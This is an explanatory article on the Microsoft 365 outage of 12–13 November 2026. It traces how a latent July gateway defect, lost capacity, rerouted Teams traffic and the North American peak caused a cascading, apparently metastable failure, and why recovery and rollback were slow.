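# The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 and its effect on Copilot and connected AI tools

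## What failed on 12 and 13 November 2026

The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 was a worldwide failure of Microsoft's subscription suite of online office services, such as email and file storage. On Thursday 12 November most users lost access to their email. Parts of Teams, the suite's program for chat and video meetings, and of Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant, also stopped working, as did the links that let Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT read a user's Microsoft 365 data. By Microsoft's count the disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC that day (11:20 a.m. in New York) to 16:10 UTC on Friday 13 November. It affected 74 countries, according to Constantin (2026), *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*. Microsoft later traced the failure to a software defect in the servers that receive users' connections. It found no sign of an attack, as Charles Lamanna,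 a Microsoft executive vice president, had said on the first night, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft services outage* (2026). IANS's *Microsoft sees no cyberattack sign in outage* (2026) quotes a company statement from the next day, which repeated that there was "no evidence of malicious activity".

### The services

Exchange Online is the part of Microsoft 365 that stores and delivers email and calendars. Most people reach it through Outlook, on a computer, on a phone or in a web browser. News outlets often described an Outlook outage in their headlines, as in The Straits Times' *Microsoft Outlook, Teams outage eases after over a day; recovery timeline uncertain* (2026), but the fault was in Microsoft's servers, not in Outlook. Switching to another mail program didn't help. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), a consultancy's summary of Microsoft's final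 report, the routes that failed included all forms of Outlook, Exchange ActiveSync (a standard that many phones' built-in mail apps use) and the programming interfaces that other software uses to read mail.

Teams handles chats, calls and meetings, but it takes its calendar from Exchange Online. Calendar functions could therefore fail while most calls and chats continued, as IANS reported from Microsoft's public service notice. Copilot also depends on Exchange Online. It answers questions partly from a user's email, calendar, chats and files, and it loses some of that material when it can't reach the mailbox.

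A connector is software that lets an AI assistant read from, or act in, another company's service with the user's permission. Someone who has connected Claude or ChatGPT to Microsoft 365 can ask the assistant to find a message or summarise a week of meetings. The assistant runs on Anthropic's or OpenAI's computers, but the connector has to fetch the messages from Exchange Online.

### The path of a request

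Users reach these services through a gateway, a group of servers that receives connections from the internet and passes them on. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), a plain-English account for Office users, calls it the "front door".

When someone checks for new mail in Outlook on a phone, the app first looks up the network address for the mail service's name. It then opens an encrypted connection to a gateway server at that address. The gateway passes the request to the Exchange Online server that holds the mailbox. That server sends any new messages back through the gateway, so the phone never connects to the mailbox server directly.

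On 12 November the failure was at the gateway. Stored mail stayed in place, and Office Watch reported that no email had been lost. But phones had no other way to reach the mail, so when the gateway didn't answer, the app tried again, as mail programs ordinarily do.

A server's capacity is the number of requests it can handle at once, and its load is the work it has at a given moment. For example, a hypothetical gateway might have 6,000 connections shared equally among ten servers, each with room for 1,000. Each server carries 600. If two servers stop, the remaining eight carry 750 each and users notice nothing. If five stop, the other five would need to carry 1,200 each, which is more than their capacity.

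Operators keep that spare room so that when a server or group of servers fails, software can automatically move the traffic to others that still work. This is called failover, and it usually prevents a broken machine from causing an outage, but it needs somewhere to send the traffic. According to buckleyPLANET's *What I'd take from last week's Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), which interprets Microsoft's preliminary report for administrators, Teams, the Office apps and the file services SharePoint and OneDrive were able to move off the faulty gateway. Exchange Online was too big to move, so email stayed down longest. Inside the gateway, failover made the problem worse because each server that failed left more work for the rest.

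### How long it lasted

Published figures for the length of the outage run from just under 18 hours to more than 30, mostly because the sources counted different things. Besides Microsoft's own times, two measurements from outside the company are useful. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) uses internet traffic data from Kentik, a network-monitoring firm. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (2026), by Redmond, who writes about Microsoft 365 for administrators, gives the duration of the email loss at a single customer, Redmond's own organisation.

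| Who counted | From (UTC) | To (UTC) | Length | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, impact on customers | 16:20, 12 Nov | 16:10, 13 Nov | 23 h 50 min | Disruption to customers, including partial or intermittent trouble |
| Microsoft, whole incident | 16:20, 12 Nov | 04:15, 14 Nov | 35 h 55 min | The above, plus extra monitoring and the clearing of delayed email |
| Infoblox, from Kentik's data | about 17:35, 12 Nov | about 11:20, 13 Nov | about 17 h 45 min | The collapse of Exchange Online traffic |
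| Redmond | 16:20, 12 Nov | about 10:00, 13 Nov | nearly 18 h | One organisation's loss of email |

Microsoft's official start time is 16:20, but its monitoring had flagged a rise in connection problems at 16:03, as buckleyPLANET notes, and isolated servers had failed before that. Redmond also found a start time of 10:05 in Microsoft's service history and took it for an error. It might be a time-zone mistake, since 10:05 US Central time is 16:05 UTC, but that is a guess.

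When the outage ended also depends on how it is defined. After 16:10 on Friday, Microsoft's engineers continued to monitor the repaired servers and clear the backlog of mail, and the company kept the incident open for another twelve hours. Several press reports appeared during that period. Millward (2026) wrote in *Microsoft 365 Outage* on Friday evening that Microsoft still had no estimate for a full resolution more than 30 hours after it began investigating. That was accurate, but it does not mean that email was down for 30 hours. The "more than 24 hours" in The Straits Times is also slightly longer than Microsoft's own count of the impact.

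Kentik's timing is based on a narrower measure, the volume of Exchange Online traffic. The firm combines traffic records from broadband providers with the domain names that subscribers' devices look up before connecting. It needs the names because many Microsoft services share the same machines, so an IP address alone often can't show whether a connection was for email or Teams. Exchange Online traffic collapsed about 75 minutes after Microsoft's official start time for the outage, so the trouble was probably patchy for the first hour or so, with much of the mail traffic still getting through.

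Infoblox first gives 11:20 as the time service returned to normal, but later as the time traffic began to recover, in waves. The second description fits the other evidence better. According to IANS, Microsoft's public status page still showed degraded service at 12:58 UTC, and Office Watch dates the full return of webmail to 14:17. The figure of almost 18 hours is best taken as the length of the near-total failure, with partial trouble before and after it. Redmond's organisation got its mail back somewhat earlier than most, and others will have waited longer, because the severity varied by region and by how people connected.

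### Where the evidence comes from

Only Microsoft can inspect its gateway, so every account of the cause relies on what the company chose to publish. After a large outage, Microsoft gives customers a preliminary post-incident report and then a final one. In a notice about a much shorter outage in April 2026, preserved in Missouri S&T's *Microsoft 365 services degraded* (2026), it promised the first within two business days and the second within five. The November reports, dated 15 and 20 November, met that timetable. Microsoft filed the event under two numbers, EX1550543 for email and MO1550821 for the wider suite, and put both reports in the admin centre, a website for customers' administrators. Office Watch reprinted the preliminary report, and 365Fanatic offers the final one for download.

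Microsoft's preliminary and final reports give different reasons for the gateway's reduced capacity. According to Constantin, the preliminary report said that part of the capacity was out of service because of an unrelated issue the day before. Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026), which replaces the preliminary one, attributes the reduction to planned maintenance. The two explanations may both be true, since an issue one day can lead to maintenance the next, but they give different impressions of how ordinary the day was. Much of the detailed coverage appeared on 16 November and follows the preliminary report, but the final report is the better source where the two disagree.

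Even the final report is Microsoft's account of its own failure, addressed to customers who may want money back. Its list of affected services can also mislead, because it names fourteen services without showing how badly each was affected. Exchange Online, which most users could not reach at all, appears alongside Teams, where most meetings went ahead, and Universal Print, a printing service.

Most news stories quote the public account that Lamanna, executive vice president for Copilot, Agents and Platform, posted on X on 16 November. *Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) quotes its opening apology and the "three main factors" to which Lamanna attributed the failure. Anyone can read the post, unlike the material in the admin centre. But Lamanna called the post an abridged version of that material, so a story that cites both the post and the preliminary report has only one independent source.

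Kentik's traffic data are the best independent check on Microsoft's account. They support it on two important points: email traffic fell worldwide, and traffic to Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive kept to its normal daily pattern. The data can't show what caused the outage, whether a particular person could read a particular message, or whether one feature of Copilot had failed while the rest of the program kept running. Infoblox takes its explanation of the defect from Lamanna's post, so its agreement with Microsoft about the cause isn't independent evidence.

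The main evidence for the outside AI tools comes from status pages, where companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI publicly log faults in their own products. A status page shows what the company acknowledged and when it posted the notice. The fault may have begun earlier, and the pages seldom include the number of affected users.

The largest numbers in the coverage came from Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working for them. TechSpot's *Microsoft struggles to restore Outlook, Teams, and other services* gives nearly 150,000 reports from the early part of the outage. AiSeek's *Microsoft's global Outlook and Teams outage eases after more than 24 hours* (2026), an automated summary of a Japan Times story, puts the worldwide total above 7.4 million, with a peak of almost 20,000 reports a minute, more than 1,500 times the usual rate. One person can file several reports,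 and many people who lost their email will never have visited the site, so these totals don't show how many people were affected. Users also tend to name whichever program they are using, so a surge of complaints about Outlook or Teams is good evidence that something had gone badly wrong but doesn't reliably show which servers had failed.

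## How the gateway servers failed and the failure spread

### The July fix

In July 2026 Microsoft began installing a change to Windows on its gateway servers. The change was a repair for an earlier problem with those servers, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), which draws on a copy of the preliminary report. It also introduced a latent defect, a software fault that does no visible harm until particular conditions occur, and this new defect later brought down the gateway. Kelly's article attributes the outage partly to a "previously-encountered bug", which conflates the new defect with the earlier problem.

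Microsoft made the change only for the gateways. In its final report, Microsoft says the defect was in a configuration that Exchange Online uses and isn't in the standard version of Windows. Office Watch could therefore tell its readers that they had nothing to repair on their own PCs. For the same reason, the many ordinary Windows machines couldn't have exposed the defect early.

Microsoft installed the change over several weeks. It releases changes like this in stages so that engineers can watch for trouble on the first servers before updating the rest. Staging works well for faults that appear quickly, but this one appeared only under heavy load. The change reached every gateway server, and Microsoft saw no ill effect for more than three months.

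### How a lock can stall a large server

A modern server has many cores, processing units that work at the same time. Cores often need the same piece of data, such as a list of open connections, and two cores could corrupt it if they changed it at the same time. Programmers prevent this with a lock, which only one core can hold at a time, so any other core that needs the data has to wait. Lock contention is the slowdown that occurs when many cores wait for the same lock.

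The July change caused contention inside a Windows process on the gateway servers, and this used up their processing power and memory. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026), which reprints part of a Register article, quotes this explanation from the preliminary report.

An invented example shows why the number of cores matters. Suppose each task on a gateway server takes 32 microseconds (millionths of a second) and needs the lock for one of them. A core that never waits finishes 31,250 tasks a second, so sixteen such cores finish 500,000. But only one core can hold the lock at a time, so no server can finish more than a million tasks a second, however many cores it has.

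In general, if each task holds the lock for time L and spends time W on other work, a server with N cores can finish at most N/(L + W) tasks per unit of time, or 1/L if that is lower. The two limits are equal when N = (L + W)/L, which is 32 cores in this example.

| Cores (all figures invented) | Tasks per second if no core had to wait | Tasks per second with the lock | Cores waiting at full load |
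|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 500,000 | 500,000 | Almost none |
| 32 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Few |
| 64 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 32 |
| 96 | 3,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 64 |

The table assumes that cores reach the lock at evenly spaced moments. In practice some arrive at the same time, so waiting becomes noticeable a little before 32 cores. On the 16-core server, the lock is free about half the time and the machine looks healthy. The 96-core server has six times as many cores but finishes only twice as many tasks, because two-thirds of its cores are waiting at any moment.

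Real locks can behave worse than this. A waiting core often checks the lock repeatedly, which keeps it busy without finishing any work and can slow the core that holds the lock. Adding cores can then reduce the number of finished tasks. This may be part of what Microsoft meant when it wrote that the contention was worse on newer machines with more cores.

Even a large server runs normally while tasks arrive more slowly than the lock can pass them through. Suppose the 96-core server receives 700,000 tasks a second at the busiest time of an ordinary day. The lock is in use 70% of the time, and most tasks get through with little delay. The server can take only about 1.43 times as much work before the lock is always in use. An operator who looked only at processor use would think it could take four times as much, because the cores are less than a quarter busy.

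Beyond that limit, a slow server can become unusable within minutes. If tasks arrive 1% faster than the lock allows, at 1,010,000 a second, the queue grows by 10,000 every second. After ten minutes, 6 million tasks are waiting and a new one waits about 6 seconds. If each task takes up 10 kilobytes, the queue alone fills 60 gigabytes of memory. These figures are invented too, but the sequence matches Microsoft's account, in which requests built up until the servers stopped responding.

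### Why the tests missed it

Microsoft had tested the change under heavy load, and it passed. Microsoft explained in its preliminary report, as excerpted by Slashdot, that "our load testing tended to focus on weaker hardware with fewer cores". Information Age went further, reporting that the tests used only older and weaker machines. Microsoft's wording allows for some tests on larger servers, though evidently none that exposed the defect.

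Lock contention usually appears on large machines before small ones, so a change that passes tests on a small machine can still fail on a large one. Shortages of memory or processing power usually show up on small machines first, which is why testing on weak hardware is often the cautious choice. In the invented example, the 16-core machine runs out of cores at 500,000 tasks a second, when the lock is only half used. Engineers who tested it to that point might reasonably expect a 96-core machine to manage 3 million tasks a second, but it would stall at 1 million.

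According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026), Microsoft also acknowledged that its tests did not reproduce the mix of customer traffic and hardware that exposed the defect. The kind of traffic matters because some requests may need the lock more often or hold it for longer. If each task in the example needed the lock for 2 microseconds instead of 1, the server's limit would halve.

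The quiet months after July tested the new code only at the loads that happened to arise, though they look like a much longer and more realistic test because the code was serving real customers on real servers. In the example, a server could handle 700,000 tasks every working day for three months without any sign that it would fail at a million.

### Three conditions on the day

In its final report, Microsoft says three conditions together triggered the defect: reduced capacity, the movement of Teams traffic to the Exchange Online gateway, and peak traffic in North America.

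The gateway lost server capacity first, and by 12 November nearly 14% of it was out of service, according to the preliminary report. According to Slashdot's extract, the missing servers were already being returned to service, and Microsoft believed it had "sufficient capacity headroom" without them. Microsoft first attributed the loss to an unrelated issue and later to planned maintenance. The change matters for judging its decisions because maintenance, unlike a fault, can usually be scheduled, and can be postponed if something else goes wrong.

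Whichever reason is right, the estimate of spare capacity was wrong, and the lock example suggests how operators could have made that mistake without being careless on the day. Operators commonly judge spare capacity by how busy the processors are or by how much load a server handled in testing. Neither measure would have revealed the lower limit that the July change had created. Microsoft told customers that the lost capacity had no effect by itself, which is probably true.

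Microsoft 365 has two gateway systems, which the company describes as independent and "heterogenous", meaning that they are built differently, so a defect in one is less likely to exist in the other. Teams normally used the alternate gateway. At around 01:20 UTC on 12 November, about 15 hours before the outage, a problem there caused Teams traffic to move automatically to the primary gateway, which also served Exchange Online. Office Watch calls the move routine. It increased the load on the primary gateway and changed the pattern of traffic. According to Information Age, Microsoft thought that the extra load made contention more likely.

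The Teams failover and the loss of capacity were both in place through the night in North America and the whole European working morning. Some news accounts compress this sequence. In Slashdot's extract, for example, the two "happened at once" and produced a surge. Isolated servers failed in some regions during those hours, according to Information Age, but the gateway as a whole kept working, which shows that the two conditions weren't enough to bring it down without the North American peak. Microsoft also had most of a day to notice the failures and move Teams back, although a few failed servers in a worldwide system may not have looked unusual.

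The North American peak came as expected at 17:00 UTC, when it is noon in New York, 11 a.m. in Chicago and 9 a.m. in Los Angeles, and offices across the continent are open. The gateway had handled a similar peak every working day since July, so the peak alone wasn't enough to cause the failure either. It was the only one of the three conditions that Microsoft could predict to the hour.

Microsoft also changed how it classified the causes. In the post of 16 November, Lamanna listed "three main factors": the defect, the Teams traffic and the missing capacity. The peak was mentioned only as the time when they coincided. In the final report, Microsoft names the defect as the cause and lists the Teams traffic, the missing capacity and the peak as three conditions. It adds that these conditions, even combined, were within normal limits and would have caused no disruption without the defect. This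 is a stronger claim than the earlier one that the capacity loss was harmless by itself. It shifts the blame from the decisions about capacity and traffic made on 11 and 12 November to the July code. The claim is plausible, but only Microsoft has the measurements to test it.

### Why each failure caused more

Failover is the right response when a machine breaks, but not when it fails from too much load, because the load then moves to machines that are already close to the same limit. Those machines can then fail too, which engineers call a cascading failure.

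In a hypothetical gateway, 100 identical servers share the load equally, and each server's load at an ordinary North American peak is its normal share. If the gateway loses 14 servers, or 14%, and Teams adds 10% to the total load, the remaining 86 servers carry 110 normal shares, or about 1.28 each. If ten more fail, the remaining 76 carry the same 110 shares, or about 1.45 each. Only the 14% figure comes from Microsoft, and the others are invented.

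What happens next depends on the load at which a server stops responding. If the limit is 1.5 times the normal share, the 76 remaining servers hold, and users probably don't notice the loss of the other ten. If the limit is 1.4 times, all 76 are overloaded and the whole gateway fails. The eighth failure would have been enough to cause this.

In the lock example, the limit of a million tasks a second is about 1.43 times the normal share of 700,000. The table uses this limit to show how much each condition reduced the margin of safety.

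| Situation (invented, except the 14%) | Load on each working server, as a multiple of its normal share | Further failures that would overload all the rest |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 servers working, no Teams traffic | 1.00 | 31 |
| Teams traffic added | 1.10 | 24 |
| 14 servers out | 1.16 | 17 |
| 14 out and Teams added | 1.28 | 10 |
| The same, at an hour with 60% of peak traffic | 0.77 | 40 |
| 14 out and Teams added at the peak, but no defect | 1.28 | 61 |

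The last row assumes that without the defect each server could use all 96 cores and handle 3 million tasks a second. The gateway could then lose 60 of its remaining 86 servers and still carry the load. If the real numbers were similar, Microsoft was right that the conditions were harmless without the defect. The table also shows that the isolated failures mattered because losing ten servers, which would cause little trouble at a quiet hour, would use up all the gateway's spare capacity at the peak.

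A real collapse would be more gradual than the one in the calculation, where 76 servers fail together, for two reasons. Load is never shared quite equally, so some servers pass their limit while the average is still safe, which is one way the first isolated failures could have begun. The gateway's hardware was also mixed, and older servers with fewer cores were less prone to contention.

Once the collapse has begun, though, each further failure increases the load on the remaining servers. With 60 servers left, each would have to carry 1.83 times its normal share; with 40 left, 2.75 times; with 20 left, 5.5 times. Users' programs add to the load by repeatedly trying to connect. The surest way to stop the collapse is to turn some traffic away. In the example, 76 servers could safely handle 76 million tasks a second and 77 million were arriving, so refusing little more than 1% would have saved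 the rest.

A cascade can look to engineers like a sudden rise in demand, because every server that still works receives far more traffic than usual. Microsoft's engineers received a high-priority alert about Exchange Online at about 16:20 UTC. Information Age reports that by 19:20 the engineers had established that the extra load came from servers dropping out, not from an overall increase in traffic. The collapse had already passed its worst point, when, according to Microsoft, more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive. It reached that point in under two hours.

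### What the traffic data show

Infoblox's study of Kentik data shows the same collapse from outside Microsoft's network. The data consists of flow records, which routers produce in standard formats such as NetFlow. Each record lists a connection's time, the addresses at both ends and the amount of data transferred, but not the contents of any message.

Kentik labels each flow by the domain name the device looked up beforehand. Because the records come from broadband providers, they may underrepresent large offices with their own lines to the internet. The data are therefore better evidence of the timing and shape of the collapse than of the exact number of business users who lost their email.

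| Time (UTC), 12 November | What happened to Exchange Online traffic |
|---|---|
| 17:33–17:34 | Santiago and Chicago fall |
| Within the next eight minutes | Most of the United States and Canada follow |
| 17:49 | Half of the 32 locations that went dark are below half their normal traffic |
| By 17:52 | London, Brazil and India have fallen |
| Soon after 17:52 | Mexico, the US West Coast and Singapore fall |
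| About 18:35 | Total traffic is down 84% |

Infoblox dates the start of the collapse to 17:35, so half of those locations had lost most of their traffic within 14 minutes. The locations are probably where Microsoft's network receives the traffic, not where the users were, because they include Gävle, a Swedish town where Microsoft has data centres. If so, the table shows the order in which the gateway sites failed.

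After about 75 minutes of patchy trouble, most of North America lost service in less than ten minutes. This pattern fits a cascade, in which gateway servers fail one by one and the rest absorb the load until they no longer can. West Coast offices opening at 17:00 may have added the last of the load. This explanation is an inference, because neither Infoblox nor Microsoft gives a minute-by-minute count of failed servers.

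Traffic fell in India after 11 p.m. local time and in Singapore at nearly 2 a.m., when few people in either place were reading work email, so local demand can't have overloaded the servers. The US West Coast, where the working day had just begun, went down at about the same time as Singapore and after India. If the sites failed from overload, as Microsoft's account implies, the load in Asia must have come from elsewhere, most likely from the failed servers in the Americas. Infoblox also found that a few places, including Vienna and Gävle, picked up traffic in the following hours, which is further evidence that connections were moving between regions.

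Microsoft's figure of more than 80% and Kentik's 84% measure different things. Microsoft counted servers that had stopped responding, while Kentik measured the fall in traffic, which also depends on how much the surviving servers could carry. In the invented example, 20 surviving servers working at their limit would carry nearly 29% of normal traffic, but Kentik measured only 16%. If the two figures describe roughly the same moment, the surviving servers were on average carrying no more than their ordinary load, and perhaps less, even though far more traffic was trying to reach them. Servers that were stalling or restarting would explain this. The traffic data therefore can't confirm Microsoft's server count, but they make a much smaller failure very unlikely.

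### Why the partitions didn't contain it

The collapse should have stopped at a regional boundary. Microsoft divides its network into partitions, separated by barriers it calls bulkheads, to keep a fault in one from reaching the rest. Information Age's account of the preliminary report calls the partitions "capacity units" in different regions.

Bulkheads work against failover by limiting how far redirected traffic can go, even if this leaves some users without service. Letting traffic move freely is better for everyone when one server breaks, but if a whole region is overloaded, it can leave everyone worse off by sending other regions more traffic than they can handle.

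Suppose the invented gateway's 100 servers are all working and are split into two groups of 50, one for the Americas and one for the rest of the world. At the North American peak, with the extra 10% for Teams, the American group carries 55 normal shares. The other group, where it is evening or night, carries 22, or 0.44 per server. If the American group fails and the bulkhead keeps its traffic from crossing over, users in the Americas lose their email, but the other 50 servers continue at less than a third of their limit. If all the traffic crosses over, those 50 servers must carry 77 shares, or 1.54 each. That is above the limit of 1.43, so they fail too and the outage becomes worldwide.

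The failure of the bulkheads is a separate fault from the July defect, and it may have mattered more to most of the 74 affected countries. The defect explains why servers stalled under load, but not why load from an American working day reached servers in Singapore in the middle of the night.

Lamanna acknowledged in the post on X that the bulkheads had not stopped the cascade. Microsoft attributed this to "a separate issue" in the preliminary report, and Office Watch observed on 16 November that the company had not yet explained what it was. The Kentik data show that the sites went down over roughly 20 minutes, which fits a load spreading from one region to another better than a single shared component failing everywhere at once. The data can't show whether the bulkheads were set too loosely, had stopped working earlier without anyone noticing, or gave way under the load.

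## Why recovery took most of a day

The gateway collapsed in under two hours, but Microsoft then took almost 22 hours to restore it. A restart could bring a stalled server back but couldn't keep it running, because the server still contained the July defect and phones and computers around the world were waiting to connect.

### The sequence of events

Microsoft's automatic systems responded before its engineers did. According to Microsoft's *Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2026), automation began redirecting users to other servers at 16:17 UTC on 12 November, three minutes before the high-priority alert about Exchange Online. The redirected traffic helped bring down the servers that received it.

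The table combines times from Microsoft and outside observers, including those in CircleID's article on the Kentik traffic data, *How Microsoft's Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe*.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 Nov, 16:17 | Automation starts redirecting traffic | Microsoft |
| 16:20 | High-priority alert about Exchange Online | Microsoft |
| By 19:20 | Engineers establish that servers are dropping out and that overall traffic has not risen | Information Age |
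| Overnight in the US | Tokyo, Sydney and Pune recover partly; most sites stay down | Infoblox |
| 13 Nov, 07:20 | Engineers start installing the fix, first in Asia Pacific and then in Europe | Office Watch |
| About 10:00 | Email starts to reach Redmond's organisation again | Redmond |
| About 11:20 | Worldwide email traffic starts to recover | Infoblox |
| 14:17 | Webmail is back to normal worldwide | Office Watch |
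| 16:10 | Microsoft's official end of the disruption | 365Fanatic |
| 18:10 | Email traffic is about 6% above its expected level | CircleID |
| 14 Nov, 04:15 | Microsoft closes the incident after clearing delayed email | 365Fanatic |

The fix came 15 hours into the outage, nearly two-thirds of the way through. Microsoft wrote it only after engineers had confirmed that the July defect was the cause. The engineers' finding at 19:20 on the first evening did not explain why the servers were failing.

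The partial recoveries in Asia never became a general recovery. Infoblox gives no exact times for them, so some may have been early results of the fix, which went to Asia first. Others probably came from unrepaired servers that worked for a while.

### How waiting devices kept the servers down

When a mail program loses its connection, it tries again. This is useful after a brief fault, because the user gets the mail without doing anything, but during a long overload the retries add to the load. The server has to set up an encrypted connection for each attempt, and it may do most of the work on a request before the program stops waiting. If a program waits 30 seconds for an answer that takes 40, the server's work is wasted, and the program soon sends the same request again.

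Kentik's data show this from outside Microsoft's network. Infoblox counted new traffic flows per second in each direction and compared them with the expected level for the time of day. Within an hour of the collapse, responses from Microsoft had fallen to about 73% below that level. Attempts by users' devices rose to as much as 68% above it. If attempts and responses are normally about equal in number, only about one in six attempts got a response at the worst point.

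Not all of those responses were successes, because a refusal also counts as a response. Total email traffic fell by 84%, more than the number of responses did, so the average connection that got a response carried only about 60% of the usual data. That would make sense if many of the responses were error messages or broke off early.

The loss of servers added more load to the remaining ones than repeated attempts did. With only a fifth of the gateway working, each remaining server receives five times its normal load even if no device tries twice. The extra 68% from repeated attempts raises that to 8.4 times. This calculation assumes that both figures describe the same moment. It probably understates the effect of repeated attempts, because it counts each new connection as an ordinary request, and a new connection usually takes a server more work.

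Infoblox also found that attempts fell overnight while responses stayed low, so the number of waiting devices can't fully explain the slow recovery. The servers that came back were also too few to handle even a moderate load.

Automatic recovery tools usually restart failed servers one at a time, check that each one responds, and return it to service while the rest of the gateway carries the traffic. Microsoft said its own tools "were not designed to restore service from this broad unresponsive state". With more than 80% of the servers down, a server that passed its check received several times its normal load as soon as it returned to service.

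The invented gateway from the previous section illustrates the difficulty. It has 100 servers, and each can handle about 1.43 times its normal peak share with the defect, or 4.29 times without it. By night the load is 60% of the peak, and Teams traffic has moved away. If 20 servers are working and one more restarts, each of the 21 receives nearly 2.9 shares, twice its limit with the defect, and the new server soon stalls again. The table shows how many servers must be working at once for the gateway to stay up.

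| Load on the gateway (invented, except the 68%) | Servers needed with the defect | Servers needed without it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of peak | 42 | 14 |
| 60% of peak, with 68% more attempts | 71 | 24 |
| Full peak | 70 | 24 |
| Full peak, with 68% more attempts | 118 | 40 |

The gateway would have needed 118 servers to handle peak traffic, including repeated attempts, but it had only 100, so restarting servers could not have restored service on the first afternoon. At night it could have recovered even with the defect unfixed, but only if 71 servers had come back online together, because restarting a few at a time would have failed.

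The devices could keep trying partly because Microsoft's network still worked, so their attempts reached Microsoft's gateway and used up capacity there. CircleID contrasts this with Facebook's outage of October 2021, when users couldn't reach Facebook's servers at all because its network had stopped announcing the routes that lead to it and other computers could no longer look up its addresses.

### Whether it was a metastable failure

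In a metastable failure, a trigger pushes a system into a bad state, such as overload, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) sets out the idea using examples from Facebook. Its definition applies to systems that receive load their operators don't control. The paper treats the feedback loop as more important than the trigger, since many different triggers can start the same loop.

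An ordinary overload ends when the extra demand ends. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) contrasts this with a metastable failure in a data centre, where the amount of work the system completes stays low even after the shock that started the failure is over.

Infoblox and CircleID both call the November outage metastable. Infoblox explains that a large enough backlog of waiting devices can keep a system down "even after the original fault is gone". That is true of metastable failures in general, but this outage didn't demonstrate it, because the July defect stayed on the servers all night and service returned after engineers removed it. Anyone who considers the defect the original cause could reasonably call this a long but ordinary failure that ended when Microsoft fixed the fault.

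The defect is unlikely to have been the trigger, though, because it had been on the servers for months and the gateway had worked during that time. The load changed on 12 November. By the early hours of the 13th, the North American peak was long over and Teams had moved off the faulty gateway. Two of Microsoft's three conditions therefore no longer held, but email was still down.

The night before, the gateway carried both Teams and Exchange Online with the same defect and reduced capacity, and only isolated servers failed. A night later, it had less regular traffic but couldn't stay up. The main difference was that most of its servers had already failed and their users were waiting.

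This fits the 2021 definition, with the peak as the trigger and the defect as a standing weakness. The invented gateway behaves the same way. Whether it works depends on its earlier state as well as on the load. At 60% of peak load, 86 working servers each carry about 0.7 of a normal share, which is less than half their limit, and they could handle 68% more attempts. If only 20 servers are working at the same load, they fail.

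The defect also helped sustain the failure by lowering the load at which a restarted server stalled. Without it, the waiting devices might not have kept the gateway down. Microsoft repaired the servers while returning them in large groups, so the evidence can't separate the two effects.

Brooker (2021) was generally favourable about the paper but wrote that it overstated its novelty, because people in control systems, health care and operations research already knew about such failures. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched public incident reports and found such failures at organisations of many sizes.

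Researchers have made more progress in predicting metastable failures than in remedying them. Bronson and colleagues described the existing remedies as ad hoc measures that engineers had adopted after particular failures, and called protection against unknown ones an open problem. Haeberlen has since proposed a simple mathematical model that can predict whether a system has a metastable state. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory with simulations and with emulators, which are programs that imitate a real service under load. Engineers can use the three together to work out the conditions in which a service becomes vulnerable.

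Such a model needs realistic figures for what a server can do, and Microsoft's tests had missed the lower limit on its larger machines, so a model built on those tests would probably have found the gateway safe. Even without knowing about the defect, Microsoft could still have used the research to ask whether the gateway could restart with all its users waiting if most of it failed for any reason.

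### Why Microsoft couldn't quickly undo the change

Operators of large online services change them constantly and rely on being able to reverse a bad change within minutes. In the public account that Constantin quotes, Charles Lamanna named three of Microsoft's usual methods for doing this and wrote that they "were unable to quickly revert the change".

- A rollback returns software to an earlier version. It is simplest soon after an update, when little else has changed. Going back to a version from before July would also have removed more than three months of later work, possibly including security repairs, and the older software might no longer have worked with the programs around it.
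- Flighting is the release of a change in stages. It helps only while some servers still have the old version, and by November none did.
- A feature flag is a switch that turns a piece of code on or off without installing new software. It can restore the old behaviour only while the old code is still there and the switch still controls it. Programmers often delete both once a change has settled in, because unused code is a source of mistakes.

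These are general reasons why such tools become less useful over time. Microsoft attributed the problem to the age of the change but didn't explain in its preliminary report how each tool had failed. The overloaded servers may have made things worse, since a machine that has run out of memory and processing power may also fail to apply a settings change.

The change was also harder to suspect because it was old. An update is an obvious suspect when a service breaks ten minutes later, but engineers investigating this outage had months of changes to consider, along with the more recent arrival of Teams traffic and the loss of capacity.

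Microsoft eventually wrote a new update by hand to reverse a single change. The update returned the affected part of Windows to its earlier behaviour and left later work in place, but Microsoft had to prepare it during the outage and install it on servers that were mostly out of action.

### Bringing servers and users back

When many devices are trying to reconnect, a service can recover sooner if they wait longer between attempts or if the operator admits them in groups. Suppose 600,000 phones have lost their connections and the restored servers can complete 1,000 new connections a second. Reconnecting every phone would take at least ten minutes. But if each phone tries once a minute, the servers receive 10,000 attempts a second, ten times what they can handle. If the overload makes most requests fail before the servers finish them, very few phones will reconnect.

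| Method (all figures invented) | Attempts per second that the servers must handle | Time until all phones connect |
|---|---|---|
| Each phone tries every minute | 10,000 | Unlimited, if the servers stall |
| Each phone tries every 15 minutes, at a random moment | 667 | 15 minutes |
| Each phone tries every minute, but the gateway admits groups of 50,000 | 833 | 12 minutes |

A phone that waits 15 minutes may sit idle for a while after the service is ready, but it connects on its first attempt. The random timing matters as much as the length of the wait. If all 600,000 phones lost their connections together and then waited exactly 15 minutes, they would all return in the same second, and the servers would need ten minutes to handle them.

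Programs usually get both benefits by waiting briefly before the first retry, roughly doubling the wait after each failure up to a maximum, and adding a random amount each time. Users then barely notice a brief fault, and programs retry less often during a long outage. The increase that Kentik measured was moderate and declined overnight, which suggests that many mail programs already do something like this. People going home and putting their laptops away could have had the same effect.

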